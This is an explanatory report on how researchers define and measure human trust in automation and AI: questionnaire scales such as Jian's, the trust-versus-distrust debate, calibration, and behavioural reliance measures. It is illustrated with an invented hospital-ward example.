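# Measuring trust in automation: one person and one system, and why team trust needs its own measures

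## What trust in automation means

Trust in automation is a person's attitude toward a machine that does part of that person's work, such as an autopilot, a factory controller, a baggage scanner or a program that recommends medical treatment. The phrase also names a line of research in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes.

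Trust in automation matters because people can trust machines too much or too little. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The engineer Thomas Sheridan argued in 1975 that trust might play the same role between people and machines as it does between people.

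### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. The agent can be a machine or another person. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a survey of the field's methods, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) write that without uncertainty and risk, certainty and control take the place of trust. For example, nobody needs to trust a calculator with a sum they have already done by hand.

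The important word in the definition for measuring trust is "attitude". Lee and See took it from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who described how beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior as far as circumstances allow. Trust is the second step in this sequence, and reliance, the researchers' term for what a person does with the machine, is the last.

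A driver in a strange city is following a navigation app to the airport. The app's trustworthiness is how good its routes are, whatever the driver thinks of it. Her trust is how far she expects the app to get her there in time. Her reliance is whether she takes the next turn it suggests. The three can easily differ. She may doubt the app but follow it because she has no map, or trust it completely but miss the turn because a truck is blocking the lane. Lee and See describe similar cases at work, where operators trust the automation and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. A record of the driver's turns is therefore fairly weak evidence of her trust.

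Nine years before Lee and See, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust differently in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They were writing about managers and employees, and they called the person who trusts the trustor and the person trusted the trustee. They defined trust as the trustor's willingness to be vulnerable to the trustee's actions, in the expectation that the trustee will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the trustee. Lee and See read this as an intention, which follows from an attitude, and they object to defining trust that way. Workload and self-confidence also shape what people do, so a researcher who treats trust as an intention or a behavior can easily mistake their effects for the effect of trust.

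The two camps are closer than they sound. Mayer and colleagues also call the willingness an attitude, and they say that a person takes a risk only by acting on it. But the two definitions lead researchers to ask different questions. "I expect this system to be right" fits Lee and See's definition, while "I would let this system decide without checking it" fits that of Mayer and colleagues. A careful person could agree with the first statement but not the second.

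Mayer and colleagues also separated trust from the reasons for it. They found that three qualities of a trustee recurred in earlier work. Ability is skill in a particular area. Benevolence is the wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. The trustor's view of these qualities and general propensity to trust people both affect trust, but they are distinct from it. Predictability alone is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust that boss with bad news. Ability in one area is also little evidence of ability in another, so Mayer and colleagues hold that the question "Do you trust them?" needs a second question, "trust them to do what?"

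Mayer and colleagues propose that before acting, people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive in the situation, and take the risk only if their trust is greater. Two people who trust a colleague or a machine equally can therefore behave differently because one has more to lose.

This account of trust fits machines imperfectly. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a trustee whom the trustor perceives as acting by its own volition. Their counterexample is a farmer who plants a crop and so takes a risk on the rain, but does not trust the weather. It is unclear whether an automatic controller is more like a colleague or more like the weather. Lee and See therefore adapted the qualities of the trustee to automation. They replaced ability with performance (what the automation does and how reliably) and integrity with process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the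 situation). They replaced benevolence with purpose (why the designers built it and whether people now use it for that), so the good intentions belong to the designers. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) explain the change from benevolence to purpose in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, noting that benevolence arguably cannot exist without intention.

This is a sensible but makeshift fix. Kohn and colleagues find that these qualities are the part of the 1995 model that carries over least cleanly to automation. The distinctions are still useful in practice, because trust that rests on only one basis breaks more easily. Someone who trusts a machine only for its track record has no other reason to trust it when it starts to fail, while someone who also understands how it works may be able to see that the failure was a special case.

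### Too much trust and too little

The report's running example is set on a hospital ward, where three nurses, Ana, Ben and Cy, work with an AI system that reads patients' records and recommends treatment. A nurse can act on a recommendation or set it aside and call a doctor. The ward and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the system recommends the right treatment for nine adults in ten but only six children in ten. Ana expects it to be right nine times in ten for everybody. With adults her trust is well calibrated, which means that it matches what the system can do. With children she over-trusts it. Had she expected five in ten for adults, she would be under-trusting it. (Lee and See call this shortfall distrust, but other researchers use that word for a separate attitude that can exist alongside trust, so "under-trust" is clearer.)

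Lee and See describe two other properties of trust besides calibration, which are resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. If the system's success with adults fell from nine in ten to five in ten and Ana's trust barely moved, her resolution would be poor. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. Ana has a single opinion of the system for both adults and children, so her trust has low functional specificity. If a software update made the system worse on Tuesday and she noticed only in the spring, her trust would also have low temporal specificity. A single overall score can hide these problems, because her average trust across patients might look about right.

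Trust affects how people use automation, and the field describes errors in that use with terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when Ana gives a child the recommended treatment without checking. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Abuse is an error by designers and managers, who automate a task without due regard for the effects on the people still working alongside the machine. Over-trust tends to lead to misuse and under-trust to disuse, but abuse can promote both, so the nurse may not be the cause of poor reliance.

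False alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley name as a common cause of disuse, show how this happens. Suppose the system also sounds an alarm for a dangerous infection, and 10 patients in every 1,000 have it. The alarm sounds for 9 of those 10 and for 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of the 108 alarms, or one in twelve, are real. If Ana stops responding, she has not badly misjudged how likely an alarm is to be real, but nine infected patients go untreated. A designer who checks only that the alarm catches 90% of infections and stays silent for 90% of everyone else will think it works well. That designer has ignored the base rate, meaning how common the infection is, when choosing how readily the alarm should sound.

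Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good results either. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by the US National Academies, describes conflicting findings on whether calibrated trust improves performance. This is partly because calibration helps only when the person and the machine are good at different things. If Ana and the system make mistakes on the same patients, knowing exactly when to defer to it won't improve her decisions.

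### Three layers of one person's trust

Ana might trust the system more than another nurse does, or more on Monday than on Friday. The best-known explanation for such differences comes from Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, a review that shares its main title with Lee and See's. Hoff and Bashir collected 101 papers, containing 127 studies from 2002 to mid-2013, in which people worked with an automated system toward some goal, and sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers.

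Dispositional trust is Ana's general tendency to trust automation across systems and settings. According to the summary by McGrath and colleagues, it is fairly stable and is influenced by age, gender, culture and personality. People with a trusting disposition are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but say that the idea needs more study.

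Situational trust depends on the difficulty of the task, the workload, the level of risk and passing states of the person, such as mood, self-confidence and how much attention she can spare. Ana may rely on a recommendation at the end of a double shift that she would have questioned that morning. Learned trust comes from experience of how the system performs. In Hoff and Bashir's model, the look of the screen or the tone of the messages affects learned trust only by changing her view of that performance.

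Each layer describes one person's trust in one system. If Ben and Cy left the ward, the model would describe Ana's trust in the same terms. Earlier theory did allow for the influence of colleagues. Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the things that shape trust, and Mayer and colleagues expect a trustor to learn about a trustee's integrity partly from third parties. But both treat other people only as influences on a single trustor, and Lee and See admitted that very little research had looked at such influences where the trustee was a machine. Kohn and colleagues explicitly limit their whole review of measures to the "operator-automation dyad", in which one operator supervises one or more automated agents. They distinguish this from a team of people and machines with distinct roles.

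### What "trust" could mean on the ward

A dyad is a pair, and dyadic trust is one party's trust in the other. It runs in one direction at a time, so Ana can trust Ben while Ben does not trust Ana. The referent is the person or thing that a question about trust refers to. In "How far do you trust it?", "it" could be the AI system, the infection alarm or the hospital's whole way of working, and people will answer without asking which one the researcher meant.

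With three nurses and one system, the nurses hold nine cases of dyadic trust. Six are a nurse's trust in a colleague, and three are a nurse's trust in the system. An ordinary study of trust in automation would measure the three cases of trust in the system. "Trust" can also mean several things besides these nine.

| Who trusts | Whom or what | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Machines in general | "Automated systems usually work." |
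| Ana | The AI system | "Its recommendations will help my patients." |
| Ana | The AI system, for children | "It will help with this patient." |
| Ana | Ben | "Ben will do his part." |
| Ana | Ben and the AI system as a pair | "When Ben uses it, he will catch its mistakes." |
| Ana | The company that built the system | "They made it to help patients." |
| Ana | The three nurses and the system together | "Our team will get this right." |
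| The nurses, as a shared view | The three nurses and the system together | "We all think our team will get this right." |
| A patient | The three nurses and the system together | "I am in good hands." |

None of these implies the next. Ana may think the system is mediocre but still trust Ben's use of it because he checks everything, or she may think highly of the system but worry about Cy, who uses its output without checking it.

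The rows also differ in their level of analysis, which is whether a claim concerns a person, a pair or a team. Ana's view of her team is one person's view, even though its referent is the team. The shared view is a claim about the team itself, so it needs evidence that the nurses share it. Suppose three nurses rate their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Answers of 4, 4 and 4 have the same average as answers of 1, 4 and 7, but only the first set shows agreement. A finding at one level also may not hold at another. If nurses who trust the system follow it more often, that would not show that wards with more trust treat their patients better.

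Organizational psychologists call this kind of shared view an emergent state, meaning a property of a team that arises from its members' interactions and can change over time. In the first week, the three nurses on the ward may each have only a private opinion of the system. After some months of handing over patients and comparing notes on odd recommendations, they may share a sense of how much they and the system can handle together, though one bad night could undo it. The National Academies committee likewise wants researchers to study trust as a process that emerges from interacting pairs and from larger networks of people and machines.

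Mayer and colleagues, writing in 1995 only about trust between people, warned that researchers who do not specify the trustor and the trustee tend to change referents and even levels of analysis. On a hospital ward, for example, a researcher could ask one staff member about "the AI" and another about "how we use the AI", then report the average as the team's trust.

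## Asking one person about one system: questionnaires

To measure how much Ana trusts the ward's AI system, researchers would usually give her a list of statements about it and ask her to rate, often from 1 to 7, how strongly she agrees with each one. They call each statement an item and the whole list a scale, and they average her ratings into a score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires.

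Researchers can't observe an attitude such as trust directly, and a person can misread any single statement, so most scales use several items and rely on the misreadings to cancel out. This works only if the items measure the same thing, which researchers check by looking at the scale's factor structure, meaning which answers rise and fall together. They also check whether the answers are reliable (consistent with one another) and whether the score is valid (reflects trust rather than a related attitude such as liking). The score should also be sensitive, meaning that it changes when the system gets better or worse.

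### The scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

In 2000 Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published a 12-item trust scale that, according to Kohn and colleagues, researchers use more than any other with a citable source. Jian's team started from words related to trust, whereas earlier questionnaires had started from a theory of trust. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, describes how they built the scale.

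Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether 138 words from questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri were related to trust, and their own written descriptions of trust supplied more. This left 96. Next, 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, with some considering trust in general, others trust between people, and others trust in automated systems. The researchers kept 30 words, half close to trust and half far from it. Then 30 more people, ten for each kind of trust, rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of these words. A cluster analysis, which groups words that people judge to be alike, gave 12 groups, and the researchers wrote one statement for each.

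Some of the statements are close in meaning to the words they were based on. For example, "beware" became "I am wary of the system". Others are further from their source words, as when the group of honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship and love became "The system is reliable".

The table shows the 12 items with invented answers from two of the nurses, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Ana has used the system for a year. She trusts it with adults but watches it closely with children. Ben started last week and has little reason to trust or distrust it.

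| Item | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system is deceptive | 2 | 1 |
| 2. The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 2 | 1 |
| 3. I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | 5 | 2 |
| 4. I am wary of the system | 6 | 2 |
| 5. The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 5 | 2 |
| 6. I am confident in the system | 5 | 4 |
| 7. The system provides security | 5 | 4 |
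| 8. The system has integrity | 6 | 4 |
| 9. The system is dependable | 5 | 4 |
| 10. The system is reliable | 5 | 4 |
| 11. I can trust the system | 5 | 4 |
| 12. I am familiar with the system | 6 | 1 |
| **Single score, with items 1 to 5 reversed** | **4.75** | **4.75** |
| **Trust score, items 6 to 12** | **5.3** | **3.6** |
| **Distrust score, items 1 to 5** | **4.0** | **1.6** |

To get a single score, a researcher reverses the five distrust items, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and averages all 12 items. Ana and Ben get the same score.

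The items mix concepts that are separate in the field's theory. "The system is reliable" is a belief about trustworthiness, "I can trust the system" is closer to trust itself, and "I am familiar with the system" is neither. Some of the seven students had rated familiarity as unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept the word because earlier questionnaires had used it.

Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalog of questionnaires at George Mason University, checked the scale against 13 guidelines for developing scales and found that it met six. The original paper does not define trust or test the scale's reliability or validity. People rated words while the scale was being developed, but it is unclear whether anyone rated the finished statements.

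The reviewers also noticed that the 12 word groups seem to match those for trust between people, which would be an awkward basis for a scale about machines. A mix-up of labels is the more likely explanation, because Jian and colleagues write that fidelity and loyalty were grouped together for machines but not for people, which fits their 12 statements but contradicts their diagrams. They called the scale a proposal and suggested validating it by letting an automated system get worse and seeing whether people both rely on it less and rate it lower.

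### One dimension or two

The single score is based on the assumption that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Jian and colleagues concluded this from a correlation of −.95 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) between how closely words related to trust and how closely the same words related to distrust. But each data point is a word, so the correlation shows only that words people associate with trust, such as "honesty", tend not to be words they associate with distrust. It does not show that someone who trusts a particular system cannot also distrust it.

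To settle the matter, researchers have to analyze people's answers about actual systems. Spain and colleagues did this in 2008 and found two related factors, according to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023). Scharowski and colleagues repeated the test with AI. They showed 1,485 US adults two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, and in one of the two the AI performed badly. The bad chatbot gave wrong answers, for example that the sky is brown, and the bad vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants filled in the scale after each video.

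Scharowski and colleagues then compared two models of the answers, one with a single attitude behind all 12 items and one with separate but correlated attitudes of trust and distrust. They judged the models partly by two standard indices, RMSEA, which should be below .06, and CFI, which should be at least .95. The single-attitude model missed both targets (.157 and .887). The two-attitude model fit better, but its RMSEA was still too high (.103) and its CFI only just met the target (.952). People's trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Positive feelings correlated more strongly with trust (.41) than with distrust (−.17), while negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (.46) than with trust (−.32).

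They advise researchers to report a trust score and a distrust score and never to combine them. For example, a designer who sees the same combined score, 4.75, for Ana and Ben can't tell that Ana needs a system that is better with children, while Ben needs practice.

The two factors may instead reflect how the items are worded. All five distrust items are unfavorable statements and all seven trust items are favorable ones. People who skim sometimes miss that a statement is unfavorable, and their mistakes make answers to the unfavorable items resemble one another. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust anyway. That is a fair reply, but no analysis of the answers can settle the question, because wording and content coincide in these 12 items. Researchers would need new items, such as a favorable statement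 about deception ("The system never hides anything from me"). If answers to it grouped with answers to the distrust items, the case for two dimensions would be much stronger.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors, with "I am wary of the system" falling between them. But they kept the single score, because the 12 items had a Cronbach's alpha of .94. Alpha is the usual estimate of reliability. In its standardized form it depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r:

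α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Twelve items with an average correlation of .57 give an alpha of .94, but alpha can be high even when the items form two groups. The figures that Scharowski and colleagues report for the two halves of the scale also give an alpha of about .94 for all 12 items, although a single attitude explained the same data badly. A high alpha is therefore weak evidence for a single score. Reporting the two scores separately takes no extra effort from the people answering, and a researcher can also report the combined score for comparison with older studies.

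### Whether the form inflates scores

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (2019), Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the survey's original form skews toward positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that used this form unaltered, so the skew may affect a good deal of the literature.

The order of the items may contribute to the skew. The printed form puts the five distrust items first, and someone who has just denied that a system is deceptive, underhanded or harmful may feel some pressure to rate it well on the rest. But the skew alone does not prove this, because the content of the items could also produce it. Few people would call an assistant underhanded merely because it is incompetent. Each "not at all" on a distrust item counts as a 7 toward the trust score once a researcher reverses the item, even if the person thinks the system is useless.

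Results from McGrath and colleagues fit this second explanation. In one experiment, participants read about an AI assistant that had recommended a phone plan with poor reception. One group rated it 3.45 on the 12 items, and another rated it 2.66 on three favorable items alone. In a separate experiment, the assistant had put sponsored plans first without saying so. The gap was smaller (3.19 against 2.92), perhaps because the word "deceptive" now described the assistant. Each group had only about 45 people, so the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

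Skewed answers matter most when someone reads a score as an absolute level, for instance by concluding that nurses trust a system because their average is above the midpoint. They matter less when researchers compare two systems using the same form. Shuffling the items for each person keeps any one order from pushing everyone's answers the same way, and lets researchers test whether order affects the answers.

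### What other scales take the trustee to be

Items about deception and integrity make sense for a trustee with intentions, but Jian's scale doesn't specify whose intentions these items refer to. Other scales handle this differently.

According to Jian and colleagues, Muir and Moray started with a theory about close relationships, in which trust progresses from predictability to dependability to faith, and added competence, responsibility and reliability. In experiments with a simulated industrial process, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that models of trust between people captured some important aspects of trust in machines. But operators rated their trust in the equipment mainly by how competent they thought it was. The measure that came out of this work has two items, a trust rating on a 100-point scale and a rating of the person's confidence in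 that answer. Many later researchers drop the second item.

Some of the 19 items in Körber's 2019 scale concern the machine, such as how reliable and understandable it is, and others concern its developers' intentions. As in Lee and See's account, any good intentions belong to the designers, so Ana could think well of the company and badly of the product. According to the reviewers in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), Körber tested reliability and validity, which Jian and colleagues had not. But he added two items after the analysis, so those tests do not cover them, and he did not recheck the factor structure.

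Malle and Ullman designed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust for robots. It has 16 items on performance and moral qualities, and people can skip any they think do not apply. This helps when it is unclear whether moral questions apply to the trustee. Ana can rate how well the ward's system works and skip the questions about its morals. But two nurses' averages may then be based on different questions.

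Schaefer's scale, also for robots, has 40-item and 14-item versions. People answer many of the items with a percentage, such as how much of the time the robot will do its job properly. Researchers studying calibration can compare these answers with the system's success rate, which they can't do with a rating of 5 out of 7. If Ana answers 90% and the system is right with 60% of children, she over-trusts it.

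### What researchers use

Researchers write their own questions more often than they use any of these questionnaires. Kohn and colleagues, whose searches ran to mid-2020, found 16 types of questionnaire in use, and homemade scales were the most common measure of any kind. Most were a single question like "To what degree do you trust this system?" In an earlier review they cite, 31% of the measures were homemade rating scales.

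Homemade questions make results hard to compare. If one laboratory asks how much people trusted its autopilot and another asks how comfortable people felt with theirs, a difference in the answers could come from the autopilots or from the questions. Kohn and colleagues suspect that many researchers don't know about the published questions, since some of the homemade ones nearly repeat them. Lee and Moray had already asked operators in 1994 how much they trusted the automatic controller of a steam pump.

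### Tests with AI

McGrath and colleagues tested whether Jian's scale works for AI in two experiments, each with 270 people in the United States. Each person read a short description of one AI application and then filled in the scale. In the first experiment, the application was a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app, and it had performed well or badly. In the second, an airline booking app replaced the medical one, and the application had acted fairly or unfairly.

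Trust scores were higher for the good version in every case, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations (the typical spread of people's answers). For the medical app, the average was 4.66 for the good version and 2.66 for the bad one. Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the application, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, gender, general readiness to trust people and machines, and which version the person had read about. People who generally trust machines tended to give higher scores, though not consistently when the application had performed badly. General trust in other people was mostly unrelated to the scores, so colleagues who readily trust people may not be the ones who trust the system.

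The researchers then made a short form, the S-TIAS. They compared the 12 items by how well each fitted the rest and how well it predicted intention to use the application. The familiarity item was weakest, correlating at only .33 to .39 with the whole scale. They kept items 6, 10 and 11 in the table above, about confidence, reliability and trust, and replaced "the system" with "the AI assistant". In two further experiments, with 182 and 180 people, everyone read about the phone-plan assistant, then half answered the long form and half the short one.

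| | Good or bad advice, 12 items | Good or bad advice, 3 items | Fair or unfair ranking, 12 items | Fair or unfair ranking, 3 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the bad and good versions | 3.45 and 5.05 | 2.66 and 5.22 | 3.19 and 4.79 | 2.92 and 5.30 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Cronbach's alpha | .95 | .97 | .95 | .97 |
| Weight of trust in predicting intention to use (β) | .83 | .75 | .66 | .92 |
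| Share of variation in intention explained by the full model | 80% | 85% | 76% | 88% |

On these figures, the short form does at least as well as the long one, even when the assistant's failing was unfairness, which none of the three items mentions. But McGrath and colleagues chose the items partly because they predicted intention to use, and then judged the short form partly by whether it predicted intention to use. The new participants make this a real test, but the way the items were chosen favors the short form.

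An alpha of .97 from only three items is also a sign of redundancy. By the formula above, the items correlate at about .92, so people were answering nearly the same question three times. That makes the short form reliable, but it also suggests that one item might do almost as well alone. The short form has no distrust items, so it can't separate distrust from a lack of trust.

A bigger problem is that participants in these studies only read about an AI system or watched a video of one. McGrath and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and they call for tests against actual behavior. The good and bad versions were also very different. About eight people per group are enough to reliably detect a difference of 1.6 standard deviations, but detecting a difference of 0.2 takes nearly 400 per group. If an update made the ward's system slightly worse, a few dozen nurses might well give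 the same scores as before, even if they had all noticed a slight decline.

Researchers have also compared how sensitive different questionnaires are to changes in trust. In *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors*, which studied trust in robots using a COVID-19 triage scenario, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, another validated questionnaire and a single item were equally sensitive. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examines sensitivity in teams of people and autonomous agents. Its premise is that existing surveys come from research on people or on automation and may miss what is particular to such teams. The same issue of the proceedings includes a corrigendum (2025), which anyone citing the paper should also read.

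### A long scale, a short form or a single item

The choice of questionnaire depends mainly on how often people have to answer it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory task with an automated aid and rated their trust on a slider after each one. With Jian's 12-item scale, each person would have had to answer 480 items. Long questionnaires can also disturb the work being studied. Kohn and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating a six-item workload questionnaire raised people's workload by 18%.

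On the ward, a researcher could give the nurses all 12 items at the start and end of a month, the three-item form at the end of each shift, and one item after each recommendation. The long scale is the right choice for studying distrust or comparing results with older ones. For the single item, Kohn and colleagues recommend taking one from an established scale and citing it. "I can trust the system" is a good candidate because it correlated at .84 to .91 with the whole scale in McGrath and colleagues' data. That group plans to report on its own single-item measure. Until a single-item measure has been tested thoroughly, it is sensible to check that the single item and the long scale agree at the end of the month.

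Alpha also can't estimate the reliability of a single item, because it needs at least two. If Ana's rating moves from 5 to 4 after one recommendation, her trust may have changed or she may have pressed the wrong number, so her average over a week is more informative.

### Changing "the system" to "the AI teammate"

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items of validated questionnaires. They note that wording affects how people judge a technology, so researchers who change the items should test the scale again, but few do. They changed "the system" to "the AI" themselves, and McGrath and colleagues used "the AI assistant", so the recent evidence covers those two wordings fairly well.

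"The AI teammate" is a bigger change, because "system" is close to neutral, while "teammate" already implies a shared goal and some good will, which the items are partly meant to measure. It may also lead people to judge the AI system as they would a colleague, so that they read "has integrity" as they would if it described Ben. A higher score could then come from the word itself. The risk is greatest when a researcher compares a group that worked with "the automation" to one that worked with "the AI teammate" and words each group's items to match, because the wording then changes along with the experimental condition.

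It is safest to keep "the system" in the items and explain in the instructions which system it is, using the nurses' name for it. A researcher who needs the new wording can randomly assign half the participants to each version, after the same experience with the same system. If the averages differ, scores from the new version are not comparable with earlier work. If the items also group differently, the reworded scale may be measuring something else.

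## Watching one person use one system: reliance and calibration

Ana can rate the ward's system 6 out of 7 and still call a doctor to check half of its recommendations. Many researchers therefore record what people do with a system, either alongside a questionnaire or instead of one. Recording behavior doesn't interrupt work, and a nurse's actions affect patients more directly than her opinion of the system does. However, these records measure reliance rather than trust.

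### Accepting, switching, intervening and checking

Acceptance is how often a person does what the system recommends. It is easy to count, but it includes cases where the advice had no influence. If Ana had already decided on the recommended drug, her choice would count as acceptance even if she never read the advice.

To measure reliance, researchers have people decide alone, show them the advice, let them decide again, and count how often they switch. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people take right advice and reject wrong advice. Twenty used this two-step procedure and four showed the advice from the start, so at least two did both.

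Asking for a first answer may change the result, though. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people answered before and after seeing advice from a system that became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Their use of the advice followed these changes, but their reported trust did not change. In an earlier experiment without the first answer, trust did change. The researchers suggest that answering first may affect how people compare the advice with their own performance.

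When a machine acts rather than advises, the natural measure is how often people intervene. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, recorded how often 40 people in a driving simulator took control back from an automated car. For alarms, researchers usually split the measure in two. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, defines "compliance" as acting on an alarm and "reliance", in a narrower sense than usual, as taking silence to mean all is well. False alarms mostly reduce compliance, while missed dangers mostly reduce reliance on silence. Ana might learn to ignore the ward's infection alarm but still relax when it was quiet.

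Checking is how much a person inspects the system's work before accepting it. Researchers track eye movements, or count how often people open the data behind a recommendation. Chatbot logs also record some checking, since users sometimes question an answer or ask for its source. But as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, these logs contain what users say next and leave their beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. For example, a log may show a nurse thanking the chatbot but not the nurse's later call to a doctor.

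### What a single rate hides

Suppose Cy sees 100 patients. For each one, the system recommends either giving an antibiotic or holding off, and it is right 80 times.

| | Cy follows | Cy sets aside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All recommendations | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Cy follows 15 of the system's 20 wrong recommendations, or 75%, and rejects only 2 of its 80 right ones, or 2.5%. Raees and Papangelis call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance, so Cy has a serious problem with over-reliance and almost none with under-reliance. A researcher who used Cy's overall rate of following recommendations, 93%, as a trust score would miss this difference and conclude that Cy trusts the system a little too much, since the system is right 80% of the time.

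Nurses who follow 93% of the recommendations can differ widely in how many patients they treat correctly. One who followed all 80 right recommendations and 13 of the 20 wrong ones would treat 87 patients correctly. Another who followed 73 right ones and all 20 wrong ones would treat only 73 correctly. Cy treats 83 correctly, including 5 for whom Cy caught a wrong recommendation.

Matching the overall rate to the system's reliability doesn't solve this. A nurse who knows that the system is right 80% of the time might follow it 80% of the time, choosing at random which recommendations to follow. Out of 100 patients, the nurse would on average accept 64 right recommendations and reject 4 wrong ones, so only 68 patients would get the right treatment. Following every recommendation would have given 80. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Patton notes that people sometimes come close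 to it. The nurse's estimate of the system's reliability is accurate, but it doesn't help the nurse tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

The rate for wrong advice is also the hardest to measure, because it is based on the fewest cases. With 15 out of 20, Cy's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Measuring this rate gets harder as systems improve. If the system were right 98% of the time, a researcher would need about 1,000 patients to see 20 mistakes.

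Recording Cy's judgements before the system gave its advice would add more detail. Suppose Cy alone would have been right about 72 patients, and the system was right about 60 of them and wrong about the other 12. Cy then switched to the system's correct advice in 18 of the 20 cases where only Cy had been wrong, a share researchers call relative AI reliance (90%). Cy also kept a correct judgement in 5 of the 12 cases where only the system was wrong, a share called relative self-reliance (42%). With the advice, Cy corrected 18 mistakes and made 7 new ones, so the number of correct judgements rose from 72 to 83.

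Real experts can behave in nearly the opposite way. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. When a doctor was initially wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

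The second figure is high mostly because the doctors rarely changed their minds, rather than because they judged well when to ignore the AI. A doctor who never switched would score 100%. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the doctors switched 14% of the time, slightly more often than when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. They still gained overall because there were many more cases where the advice could correct them than cases where it could mislead them. The advice corrected 139 answers and spoiled 82, a net gain of 57 in 5,352 decisions, or about one percentage point.

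### How well reported trust predicts reliance

Reliance is a poor substitute for a trust questionnaire, because people who report more trust in automation rely on it only slightly more on average. Patton collected 25 correlations between reported trust and reliance from published experiments. They ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people. The average was about .15, which means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in reliance. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the journal version of this review, likewise concludes that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

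Most of those experiments used older kinds of automation. Studies with AI found somewhat stronger links between trust and reliance. Among the dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance, or a correlation of about .24. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), where people judged factual claims with an AI system's help, trust correlated at .425 with agreeing with the AI, explaining about 18% of the variation. These tasks differ too much to average the results, but even the highest of these figures leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in reliance unexplained.

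*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports much larger figures, with correlations of .80 to .95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer. But these correlations compare levels of trust, not people. Each data point is the share of decisions that ended in a switch after a given trust rating, such as 4. Averaging this way removes nearly all the differences between individuals. The correlations are good evidence that switching becomes more common as trust rises, but they are little help in predicting whether Ana will switch.

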